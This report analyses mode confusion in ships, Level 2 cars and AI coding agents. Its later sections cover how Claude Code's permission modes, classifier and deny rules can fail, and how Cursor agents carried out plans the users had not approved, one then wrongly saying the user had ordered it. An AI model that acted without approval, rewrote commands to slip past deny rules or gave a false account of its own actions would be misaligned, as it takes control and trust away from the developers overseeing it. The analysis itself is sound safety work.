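The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The use of backup manual mode was a contributing factor. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB also states that the design of the touch-screen controls made the operators' errors more likely.

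The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and the training did not ensure that the crew could do it. The US Navy found that nobody on the bridge watch team was properly trained to use the console to deal with a loss of steering. The lee helmsman was on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a very different control console. His experience there could have made a mistake more likely if a familiar action had a different effect on the new screen.

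Fatigue made the problem harder to solve. The NTSB found that the bridge crew, particularly the lee helmsman, was acutely fatigued. To give the crew more rest, the commanding officer had decided not to call up the larger team that Navy policy required in congested waters. The Naval Safety Command reports that three of his officers had raised the issue with him. His choice is understandable given the crew's fatigue, but it left the ship without the extra people when he ordered the change of control in heavy traffic.

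MarineLink quotes the Navy's wider review of its accidents that year, which found fundamental failures to plan, prepare and carry out ship activities responsibly. This supports the NTSB's emphasis on oversight, because the helmsman could not correct the fleet's training or the ship's watch schedule. The design still mattered, because if a transfer had required agreement from both stations, the same tired and poorly trained sailors would have had to make a second mistake before control of the steering moved.

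### Missing a change and misunderstanding one

The officers on the *Royal Majesty* did not notice any change. The screen showed the ship moving smoothly along the right track, and for most of the voyage nothing outside contradicted it. The helmsman of the *John S. McCain*, by contrast, noticed almost immediately that something had changed, because his wheel no longer worked. He mistook a transfer of control for a breakdown, and the crew then looked for a way to restore steering, although the ship had never lost it.

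The two problems call for different remedies. An alarm linked to the GPS receiver would have alerted the officers of the *Royal Majesty* to a problem they did not know about, with more than a day left to act. On the *John S. McCain*, a general alarm for a steering problem might only have reinforced the mistaken belief that the steering had failed. The helmsman and the sailor at the lee helm both needed to see that the lee helm had control.

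A machine that reads another machine's mode can follow a fixed rule. For example, STN Atlas could have programmed its autopilot to reject every position marked invalid. People at several control stations need to agree on who is in charge, which is difficult when control moves between them every few seconds. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes the *McCain* crew's problem as confusion about "who had control of what". Even a clear indicator at each station might have been hard to follow during the final transfers, which is a reason to restrict transfers as well as display them.

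Requiring both stations to agree to a transfer has a drawback, however, because another station may need to take control without waiting for an offer if the person at the helm collapses or the console fails. Backup manual mode allowed this, but the crew used it when there was no emergency. The NTSB recommended that crews use the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency, according to WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain*. This keeps the unilateral option while making an accidental transfer less likely in normal operation.

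### Changes in the Navy

At the time of the collision, the Navy had no fatigue-management programme, according to The Maritime Executive. The Naval Safety Command reports that the surface fleet has since adopted one. All surface ships must use watch schedules that generally let sailors work and sleep at the same times each day, and must protect the sleep periods of people who stand watch. A separate tool assesses how much each sailor's fatigue adds to the risk of a particular operation.

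The Navy also decided to return to physical throttles on destroyers with touch-screen controls. Two levers in different positions would make a mismatch easier to see, and a sailor could feel whether he had moved one or both. Physical throttles address the error that made the *John S. McCain* turn faster, but they alone do not prevent one station from taking the steering from another. The ships still need the restriction on backup manual mode and training in how to transfer control.

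New equipment also creates a training problem while ships have different versions. The Naval Safety Command still warns that a sailor qualified on one control system may be unable to operate another safely, as happened with the lee helmsman. Replacing the throttles ship by ship could add to these differences until the work is complete, so a sailor who changes ships would need to practise on the console he will use.

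## Cars whose steering assistance switches off while cruise control stays on

On the *John S. McCain*, one sailor could control the throttles while another controlled the rudder. Cars with partial automation also divide speed and steering between two functions. *Adaptive cruise control* holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, while *lane centring* steers to keep the car in its lane. Engineers call the combination Level 2 automation. The driver must still watch the road and remains responsible for controlling the car.

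Steering assistance and cruise control can each be active without the other, so a car can keep going at motorway speed after its steering assistance has switched off. A driver who misses this change believes the car is still steering.

### What can switch each function off

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets approval rules for these systems in countries that apply the vehicle regulations of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It treats steering assistance and cruise control as features that can be in different modes, and the table shows how its rules apply to each.

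| Event | Lane centring | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Driver turns the wheel | Gives way to the driver | Can stay on |
| Driver brakes | Can stay on | Stops until the driver restarts it |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Can stay on | Gives way, then resumes |
| Lane markings disappear | Stops if it needs them | Can stay on |
| A sensor fails or dirt blocks it | Stops if it needs that sensor | Stops if it needs that sensor |
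| Driver ignores repeated warnings | The system brings the car to a safe stop | The system brings the car to a safe stop |
| Driver switches the whole system off | Off | Off |

A driver who swerves around an object may therefore switch off the steering assistance without meaning to, which is an uncommanded change. Under the regulation, overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The regulation does not specify whether lane centring should return by itself afterwards, so cars can differ.

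The rule explicitly requires cruise control to resume after the driver stops overriding it with the accelerator, as Degani's cruise control did, but the car must now indicate that the system is active.

### A bend without lane markings

Suppose a car is rounding a gentle bend at 110 km/h with both functions on when it reaches a newly resurfaced stretch with no lane markings. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, describes the display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. That display would give the driver roughly the following cues.

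| Moment | Sees | Hears | Feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both functions on | A green steering-wheel icon and lane lines on the display | Normal road noise | Small corrections through the steering wheel |
| Lane centring stops | The lane lines vanish and the icon turns grey, sometimes after a brief yellow flash | A chime in some cars, nothing in others | The corrections stop |
| The next second or so | The car moves towards the outside of the bend | The same road noise | The same speed |

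The driver may have very little time to respond when the steering assistance switches off. If the lane leaves 0.8 metres on each side of the car and the bend has a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that goes straight on will reach the edge of its lane after about √(2 × 1,000 × 0.8) = 40 metres. At 110 km/h, this takes 1.3 seconds. This assumes that the wheels straighten immediately and the driver does nothing. The driver would have longer if the system reduced its steering gradually, and on a straight road the drift could take many seconds.

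When steering assistance switches off, cruise control still holds the speed, so the car does not slow down and alert a driver who is not looking at the display. The steering wheel feels different, but only to a driver who is holding it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of Volvo's Level 2 system in which drivers, after a month, were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Drivers used to the assistance may therefore be less likely to feel it stop. A vibrating seat could help them, as wrist vibration helped pilots.

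A lane-departure warning might not help here, because it also has to detect the edge of the lane. If it relies on the same missing markings as the lane centring, it will fail too. Like the position-fix alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, it would then not be an independent check.

### What drivers understand from the display

In the IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of the E-Class. After each video, they answered questions about whether the two functions were active and, if not, why. Half had received a brief introduction to the icons. *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) reports the full results and also compares a simple display with a more complex one.

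Almost everyone could tell when cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most people without the introduction had trouble recognising that lane centring was inactive. The introduction helped many people recognise this, but they often still could not explain why lane centring had stopped. Neither the introduction nor the choice of display helped people recognise that cruise control had not yet detected a vehicle because the vehicle was out of range.

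The icon colours may have contributed to the confusion. A grey steering wheel meant that lane centring was not steering, but a grey car meant only that cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead. A driver who learned from the steering wheel icon that grey meant "inactive" would misread the car icon.

The volunteers did not have to drive and knew they would be asked about the system, so they probably paid more attention to the icons than most drivers would. The study may therefore understate how often people miss a change on the road. It also tested only one car's display, which is now nearly a decade old. Even a short introduction helped people recognise the mode, which is a more encouraging result for training than the pilot studies might suggest.

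In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 34 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, which handles all the driving until it asks the driver to take over. The drivers concentrated on the road when driving manually, but when the car was driving itself they looked for longer at the tablet that showed the automation's status. They were looking at the right display but, as with the pilots in the 747 study, their gaze does not show whether they knew which mode the car was in.

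### Failures that leave the mode unchanged

Automation can also fail without changing mode. If lane centring stays on but follows a badly painted line out of the lane, the icon correctly stays green. The driver knows that lane centring is on but wrongly expects the car to stay in its lane, so a clearer mode display would not solve this problem.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied such *silent failures*, in which the automation misses a hazard and gives no warning. They put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator and projected information onto the view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

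Each driver met six hazards that the automation failed to handle. Three were visible in advance, such as a construction zone, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an advertising board. Drivers had to notice that a box was missing, that the green line ran through the hazard, or that the car was heading toward the hazard. They counted as taking over if they turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than 10% of the way down.

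Wang and colleagues recorded whether drivers took over in time and how much time remained. They also measured brain and muscle activity. After each event, they asked drivers about their awareness of the situation, their trust and how safe they had felt.

| What was measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful takeovers | 186 of the 218 events in the results |
| Direct effect of the overlays on success | Not statistically significant |
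| Reported awareness with boxes | 0.61 points higher than with no overlay, on answers ranging from 2.3 to 7 |
| Reported trust with the planned path | About 16 points higher than with no overlay, on answers ranging from 0 to 91 |
| Reported trust with both | About 21 points higher than with no overlay |
| Time remaining at night | About 0.6 seconds less than by day |

Drivers who reported greater awareness were more likely to take over successfully, and all three overlays were associated with greater reported awareness in the statistical model linking these measures. Wang and colleagues infer that the overlays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware. The evidence for this is weak because drivers rated their awareness after each event and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. For example, a driver who had just avoided a pedestrian might remember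 being more alert than a driver who had just hit one.

They treat the increase in trust as a benefit of showing the planned path. But the drivers gave these ratings after the automation had failed, so a display that increased their trust could make them less careful. Drivers also reported lower awareness when they saw the boxes and path together than when they saw the boxes alone, which suggests that adding information can make a display harder to use.

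The experiment had only 12 drivers for each overlay. The researchers calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the overlays. The drivers had also practised with a silent failure, so they knew the automation could miss something, and nobody was in physical danger. In the discussion, the researchers also mistakenly describe drivers as more aware at night, although the results show that drivers reported less awareness then.

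The study did not test sudden shutdowns of the automation. A projected path might also help with those, because it could vanish from the road when the car stopped steering. But a cue that vanishes is easy to miss, as the 737 trainer study found, so a signal that appears would be safer.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The regulation divides a system's modes into *off* and *on*. A system that is on is either *active*, meaning it is assisting the driver, or in *stand-by*. Stand-by is *passive* if nothing prevents the system from becoming active, and *inactive* if some condition does, such as missing lane markings. Each feature can have its own mode. The definition of active mode depends on the system's own assessment that it is within its limits, so a failure that the system does not detect does not end active mode.

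Manufacturers must "ensure mode awareness", and they demonstrate this by meeting the rules on driver information and monitoring. UNECE requires the following signals, among others.

| Situation | Required signal |
|---|---|
| A feature is active or in stand-by | An indication of its status |
| The system detects that a feature is approaching a limit | Advance notice to the driver |
| The system detects that a feature has exceeded a limit | Immediate notice, with a controllable end to the assistance |
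| At a limit, a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally | A visual warning and either a sound or a vibration |
| A failure disables only some features | A visual indication of which features remain or are missing |

The general rule for status messages lets the manufacturer use sight, sound, touch or a combination. A grey icon might therefore be enough when lane centring first stops, with a sound or vibration required only when the car starts to leave its lane. On the bend in the example, that warning could come 1.3 seconds later, and only if the car could detect a lane marking. The IIHS results are a reason to require the sound or vibration earlier.

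Driver monitoring offers some protection, but it works more slowly. Above 10 km/h, once a driver has looked away for five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back at the road. If they still do not respond, it must strengthen the warning within three more seconds and begin to stop within another ten. The car can therefore travel for up to 18 seconds, or 550 metres at 110 km/h, before it begins to stop. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away, so drivers need to be able to read the mode at a glance. According to the regulation, monitoring cannot directly detect whether a driver's mind is on the road. It also would not reveal that a driver with both hands on the wheel was wrong about the mode.

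The regulation does not allow cruise control to stay on when the driver switches the whole system off, because the car may not automatically change to another system that continuously steers or controls speed. But if only lane centring reaches a limit, cruise control may continue, which the regulation describes as a temporary drop from Level 2 to Level 1.

If both functions switched off together, the car would start to slow, giving the driver a cue that does not depend on the display. However, unexpected slowing on a motorway can surprise the driver behind, and someone who steers around a pothole may not want to lose cruise control. A loud or tactile warning while the speed stays the same avoids these problems, provided that the driver reacts quickly enough.

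Proposals from May 2026 would revise the rules on detecting limits and on when the system must default to off, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Another proposal, from April, would allow cars to omit prompts to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. More drivers might then have their hands off the wheel when lane centring stops, so a signal they can hear, or feel somewhere other than the wheel, would become more important.

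### Crash investigations

The closest crash evidence comes from Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. For *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half, mainly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 111 of the remaining 467, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer.

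These crashes, 24% of the total, fit the pattern of a driver's input having an unintended side effect. But the summary does not establish how many cars still had cruise control on, or how many drivers believed that Autosteer was still steering. Some drivers may have noticed the change but failed to regain control. NHTSA concluded more broadly that Autopilot encouraged confidence without doing enough to keep drivers engaged.

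Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it did not agree with the agency's analysis. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla acknowledged a higher risk of collision if drivers "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". The remedy was a software update with more prominent visual alerts, simpler ways to engage and disengage Autosteer, and further checks on driver attention.

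NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened an investigation into whether this remedy was enough, after 20 crashes in updated cars. Mode confusion was among the problems it would examine. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The notice does not break down the 20 crashes by cause, so they do not show whether the new alerts made drivers more aware of the mode.

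NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. NTSB found no braking or steering by the drivers or the cars just before impact. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to a driver who was impaired by alcohol, distracted, probably by a phone, and too reliant on the automation. These findings concern what drivers expected from automation that was on, rather than a mistaken belief that it was on.

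According to CBT News, the NTSB's investigation of Ford led it to criticise the company for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise remained active. A driver could then see that the car was steering and controlling its speed but forget that emergency braking was off. UN Regulation 171 seems to rule out this combination, because it allows the assistance to activate only when the car's required safety systems, including emergency braking, are functional.

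## Permission modes in Claude Code and what can change them

Claude Code, sold by the AI company Anthropic, is a *coding agent*, an AI model connected to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. A developer may leave it to work alone for hours, whereas a driver using lane centring must still watch the road. A wrong command can delete work or publish a password, so the developer has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. The *permission mode* controls this.

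The AI model, Claude, proposes an action, such as running a test. Depending on the mode, the Claude Code program then runs the action, asks the developer to approve it or refuses it. An *enforced limit* is one that the program applies whatever Claude tries. An *instructed limit* is an instruction to Claude that no software enforces.

### The six modes

Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. The table follows the page's September 2026 version and includes changes Anthropic had made by late November.

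| Mode | What Claude Code runs without asking | Label in the terminal's status bar |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Pause sign, "manual mode on" |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands, such as moving or deleting, in the project folder | Double arrow, "accept edits on" |
| Plan | Reading files, and usually exploratory commands that pass a check | Pause sign, "plan mode on" |
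| Auto | Nearly everything, with a check on riskier actions | Double arrow, "auto mode on" |
| Don't ask | Only actions that need no approval or already have it; it refuses the rest | Double arrow, "don't ask on" |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without a check | Double arrow, "bypass permissions on" |

Four of the labels start with the same double arrow, so a developer has to read the words to tell auto mode from bypass. *Plan mode* is for investigating a problem and proposing changes without making them.

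In auto mode, a second AI model, the *classifier*, reviews actions in place of the developer. Claude Code allows most file reading and edits in the project folder without this review and sends most other actions, such as shell commands, to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changes to live systems and attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere. Claude receives the reason for the block and can look for another way to do the task.

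Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August. By late November, auto mode was the built-in default for terminal sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions. Developers who have chosen their own default keep it. For anyone else, installing an update can change the mode of the next session even if nobody on their team has changed a setting. Claude Code shows a notice of the change once, at the top of the first affected session.

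### What can change the mode

| Source of the change | Did a person order it? | How Claude Code shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift+Tab in the terminal | Yes | A new label in the status bar, with no confirmation |
| Approving a plan | Yes, together with the plan | The wording of the option, then the label |
| "Yes, and switch to auto mode" in a command's permission prompt | Yes, together with the command | The wording of the option, then the label |
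| A settings file that sets the starting mode | Yes, but perhaps a colleague, long before | The label when the session starts |
| An update with a new built-in default | Anthropic did, but no user | A notice, once |
| An administrator's ban on auto mode | The administrator did, but not the user | The message "auto mode disabled by settings" |
| Anthropic switching auto mode off on its servers | Anthropic did, but no user | Claude Code reports auto mode as unavailable |
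| Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total | No | Permission prompts come back |
| A program that controls the session | Its programmer did, in advance | Depends on the program |

The last row comes from Anthropic's guide for programmers who build their own tools on Claude Code. Claude also has tools for entering and leaving plan mode, which is relevant to reports of agents leaving it without being told to. A developer can't change the permission mode by asking Claude in the chat. Typing "only plan from now on" gives Claude an instruction but doesn't change the mode.

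The pause after repeated blocks is easy to misread. Claude Code stops using the classifier and asks the developer about the next action. If the developer approves it, auto mode resumes. Approving that one action therefore also changes the mode, and a developer who expects Claude Code to keep asking about every action will be wrong after approving it. This is an unintended side effect, one of the confusing designs on Leveson's list.

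Scattered mistakes by the classifier are unlikely to cause such a pause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's staff. At that rate, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 actions. According to the documentation, the cause is more often that the classifier lacks information about the developer's systems and keeps blocking the same kind of work. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues. In the earlier engineering account, such runs ended instead.

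Other people who rely on the mode can also be wrong about it. Until version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed in it after an administrator banned auto mode, so the administrator could wrongly believe the ban was in force everywhere. If Anthropic switches auto mode off on its servers, a session that has received that setting keeps auto mode off until the session ends, even if Anthropic switches it back on.

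A developer can also follow a session on a phone or in a browser through Remote Control. Before version 2.1.202, many of these sessions did not report their mode to the app, which could then display the wrong one. The error affected only the label, since Claude Code still used the actual mode to decide what to ask permission for. As of September 2026, sessions still did not report bypass mode, so if someone at the terminal switched from plan mode to bypass, the app kept showing plan mode. The terminal showed the correct mode, but a developer following the session only by phone could not see it.

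### One key that leaves plan mode or approves the plan

Each press of Shift+Tab moves the session to the next mode. Starting from auto, the order is manual, accept edits, plan, then auto again. If the developer has enabled bypass mode, it comes between plan and auto, so stopping one press short of auto leaves the session with no checks.

While Claude is still investigating in plan mode, pressing Shift+Tab leaves the mode without approving anything. Once Claude has presented its plan and the approval prompt is open, Shift+Tab approves the plan, and Claude starts editing. A developer who wants to leave without approving must press Esc first. The September documentation said only that Shift+Tab leaves plan mode without approving a plan. The November version added the exception for when the approval prompt is open.

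A developer watching Claude investigate in plan mode may decide the idea is bad and reach for Shift+Tab. If the approval prompt opens just before he presses the keys, he approves the plan he meant to abandon. This is a mode error in the strict sense, with the same timing as on the MD-88, where the autopilot changed mode while the captain was reaching for the wheel. The developer can stop an approved plan more easily than a pilot can stop a climbing aircraft, but only if he notices that the session has left plan mode.

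Approving a plan also selects the next mode, and the first option in the list depends on the session. It normally starts auto mode, or a mode that accepts edits automatically if auto mode is unavailable. If the developer started the session with bypass enabled, the first option switches to bypass for the rest of the session, and its text includes "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" in capital letters. The capitals help anyone who reads the option, but someone who always picks the first one can end up in any of the three modes.

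### Where plan mode is only an instruction

In plan mode, Claude Code normally blocks Claude from editing the source code until the developer has approved a plan. But this block doesn't apply in interactive terminal sessions where bypass mode is *available*, meaning that the developer could switch to it. Claude is still instructed not to edit, but Claude Code lets it edit files and run commands, usually without a prompt. The few exceptions include commands that would delete something critical, such as the home folder.

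This can happen even if bypass was never active, because one startup option only adds bypass to the modes that Shift+Tab can reach. A cautious developer might use that option, switch straight to plan mode and see "plan mode on" in the status bar. The same label appears in sessions where the limit is enforced. These are two modes with one name by Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, much as RETARD stood for two different autothrottle modes on the 737.

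The difference also depends on where the developer is working. In the chat panel of the VS Code editor and in automated runs, plan mode keeps its blocks even when bypass is available. In September, the documentation described the exception as applying to all sessions with bypass available, so a developer who learned the rule then could now wrongly expect the blocks to be lifted in those two settings.

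The exception may affect many people, since Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A developer who switches from bypass mode to plan mode in the terminal gets plan mode without enforcement. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode may have fallen since auto mode became the default, because auto mode gives the same people another way to avoid prompts.

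### A spoken boundary and a written rule

A developer can also set a limit in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", which tells Claude not to upload changes to the shared copy of the code. In auto mode, the classifier enforces this limit too, blocking pushes it would otherwise allow. The limit holds until the developer lifts it in a later message, even if Claude judges that a condition for lifting it has been met.

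The classifier finds the boundary by rereading the conversation at every check; Claude Code does not store it as a rule. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text, so Claude Code compresses long conversations, a process called *compaction*. If compaction removes the message that said "don't push", the boundary is lost, and the classifier may allow the next push.

The session is in auto mode before and after, so the developer can't tell from the mode label that anything has changed. His belief was right when he wrote the message, and he has done nothing since to make it wrong. The MD-88's captain cancelled the altitude capture himself, but here the cause is the length of the conversation. The boundary is therefore most at risk in the long, unattended sessions that auto mode makes practical.

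For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a *deny rule*, a line in the settings that forbids matching actions. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass, and override rules that allow an action. A new rule now takes effect from Claude's next action instead of after Claude finishes its turn. However, a deny rule matches the text of a command, so in some configurations Claude can run the same command in a form that the rule doesn't match.

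Some rules that allow actions apply only in certain modes. Many developers have written broad rules such as "run any Python program without asking". Claude Code suspends these rules when a session enters auto mode, because they would let commands skip the classifier, and restores them when the session leaves. A developer who switches from auto to manual mode to be more careful may therefore get less protection for some commands. For example, the restored rule lets a Python program run with neither a prompt nor a classifier check. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that rules this broad were common.

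### Subagents and checks already under way

Claude can hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a separate assistant with its own instructions and record of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has a definition file, which can include a line that sets its permission mode. Claude Code ignores this line for subagents that come with a plug-in and whenever the main session is in auto mode. A May 2026 version of the guide for programmers adds that when the main session is in accept edits, auto or bypass mode, subagents inherit that mode, and nobody can override this for a single subagent.

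Suppose a developer writes a subagent for reviewing code and sets it to plan mode. If it is started from an auto mode session, it runs under auto mode's rules, even though its file still specifies plan mode. Removing tools limits a subagent more dependably. For instance, the built-in subagent for exploring code doesn't have the tools for writing and editing files.

In auto mode, the classifier reviews a subagent's task before the subagent starts, each action that needs review while it runs, and all of its work at the end. The first check is necessary because the subagent receives its task from Claude where a user's message would normally be, so from inside the subagent any task would look like something the developer had asked for. If the last check finds a problem, Claude still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

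The developer may change the mode before a classifier check finishes. Suppose Claude wants to run a command in auto mode, and the developer presses Shift+Tab to return to manual mode just before the classifier approves the command. Manual mode doesn't use the classifier, so Claude Code discards the approval and asks the developer instead. If the developer had switched to "don't ask" mode, Claude Code would refuse the command. Unlike the MD-88's autopilot, Claude Code compares the mode at the end of the check with the mode at the start, so an approval given under the old mode doesn't take effect in the new one.

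### How closely people read permission prompts

Manual mode protects developers only if they read the prompts. Anthropic tested this in the study it published in August 2026 to justify the new default. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case. The study also ran the classifier on the same commands.

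| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. If either one could stop a command, the share caught would have risen only to 89.6%. Anthropic gives the totals and the two cells where the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the table's other cells are calculated from those by subtraction.

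Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have paid less attention as the prompts piled up. But each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. The commands were also easy cases. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier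 missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged then that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Data from ordinary use agree with the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans. They may read plans more closely because plans arrive less often and describe the whole job. However, "no, keep planning" is also the normal way to ask for a revision, so some of these rejections are requests for changes rather than refusals.

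The study did not measure whether users knew which permission mode was active. Its testers saw a prompt but failed to read it properly, whereas a developer who believes the session is in manual mode when it is in bypass mode gets no prompt at all.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Developers review code after it is written, with the changes on screen, while a permission prompt interrupts other work and requires a decision about an action that hasn't happened yet.

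Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of reviewing each action closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approval prompts less closely.

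Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People are poor judges of their own attention, and the testers' 13.6% suggests that the 47.7% is too high, although the two groups did different things.

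The interviews bear more directly on mode awareness. One practitioner wanted a permanent on-screen display of the active permissions. Another had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode in which it should have asked for permission, and had refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working. It may have found a method that needed no permission, which is what developers often want after a refusal, but he could not tell whether it was still staying within his limits. Salerno and colleagues describe the silence as consistent with both explanations, though a change of mode would also have explained it.

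### Codex separates what an agent can reach from when it asks

OpenAI divides Codex's permissions between two settings. The *sandbox mode* determines which files and network connections Codex can reach, and the *approval policy* determines when it asks a person for approval.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | Read only; write within the project; full access |
| Approval policy | Ask before any command outside a trusted set; ask only to go beyond the sandbox; never ask |
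| Reviewer, if Codex asks | The user, or another AI agent |

Claude Code offers a sandbox for shell commands in addition to its permission modes. In Codex the sandbox is central, so planning works differently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells users who want to plan without making changes to switch to read-only mode. This mode enforces a limit on the agent's commands, whereas Claude Code's plan mode sometimes relies only on instructions to the agent.

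The reviewing agent resembles Claude Code's classifier but receives different evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent is given the results of earlier commands as well as the user's messages. Anthropic withholds most such results from its classifier because a web page or file could contain text written to mislead it. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine whether Claude found a name in a file or made it up.

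Administrators can restrict Codex too. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration that permits only the first two sandbox modes, so users cannot select full access.

Separate settings let a developer specify more exactly what he wants, but he has more to keep track of. The options in the table allow 15 combinations, since the choice of reviewer doesn't matter if Codex never asks. Knowing one setting is not enough, because "never ask" is fairly safe with read-only access but dangerous with full access, and the developer sees no prompts in either case.

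## Reports of coding agents leaving plan mode without an order

If only instructions keep an agent from editing in plan mode, it can stop planning because it misunderstands what the user wants. From November 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, repeatedly reported that the agent had started carrying out plans they had not approved.

According to Cursor's documentation page *Plan Mode*, the agent is meant to study the code, ask questions and write a plan, and the user then clicks a button to build it. The agent builds in *agent mode*, where it edits files and runs commands. A button below the chat shows the selected mode.

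### An instruction the user says he never wrote

A user of Cursor 2.1.36, a version from late November 2025, described his case in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*. He had asked for a plan and commented on several drafts, and the agent's latest attempt to update the plan had failed with an error. While he was away from his desk, the agent carried out the unfinished plan and created about 50 files. He also said that files were deleted and data was lost, but the longer account attached to his report mentions only new and changed files.

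The agent wrote that longer account at the user's request. When he asked how plan mode had ended, it answered that he had told it to implement the plan, which he denied. The agent then listed his messages and found no such order. However, its input did contain an instruction, formatted as a user message, to implement the plan as specified and not stop until every to-do item was complete.

The agent suggested four possible causes and said the most likely was that its planning tool had automatically marked the plan as approved. Nobody has confirmed this. Better evidence comes from *Customize build plan mode message*, a feature request that quotes the text Cursor sends to the model when a user clicks Build. That text matches the disputed instruction word for word. Cursor's software therefore probably sent the instruction, and a model that received it had good reason to start work.

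This doesn't explain why Cursor sent it. The user insisted that he had not clicked Build. A member of Cursor's staff replied that his absence ruled out an accidental click, but he could still have clicked just before leaving. The staff member also said that the team already knew of plans running without confirmation, and asked for the session's request IDs so engineers could trace what happened.

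A user of an earlier version had reported the same text in *AI implementing plans without acceptance*. He too had walked away, in his case while the agent was saving the plan to a file. He later reproduced the problem with a plan for a metro network. Cursor's staff called the problem a "confirmed bug" and said the model had hallucinated the message, but a model is unlikely to have invented the Build button's exact message for two different people.

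### "Let's use it"

In a March 2026 case, the user's own message started the build. Baumgarten (2026) reports in *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* that the agent suggested a heading for his plan and he replied "let's use it", meaning that the agent should add the heading. The agent instead carried out the whole plan. He was surprised that it could edit his files in plan mode at all.

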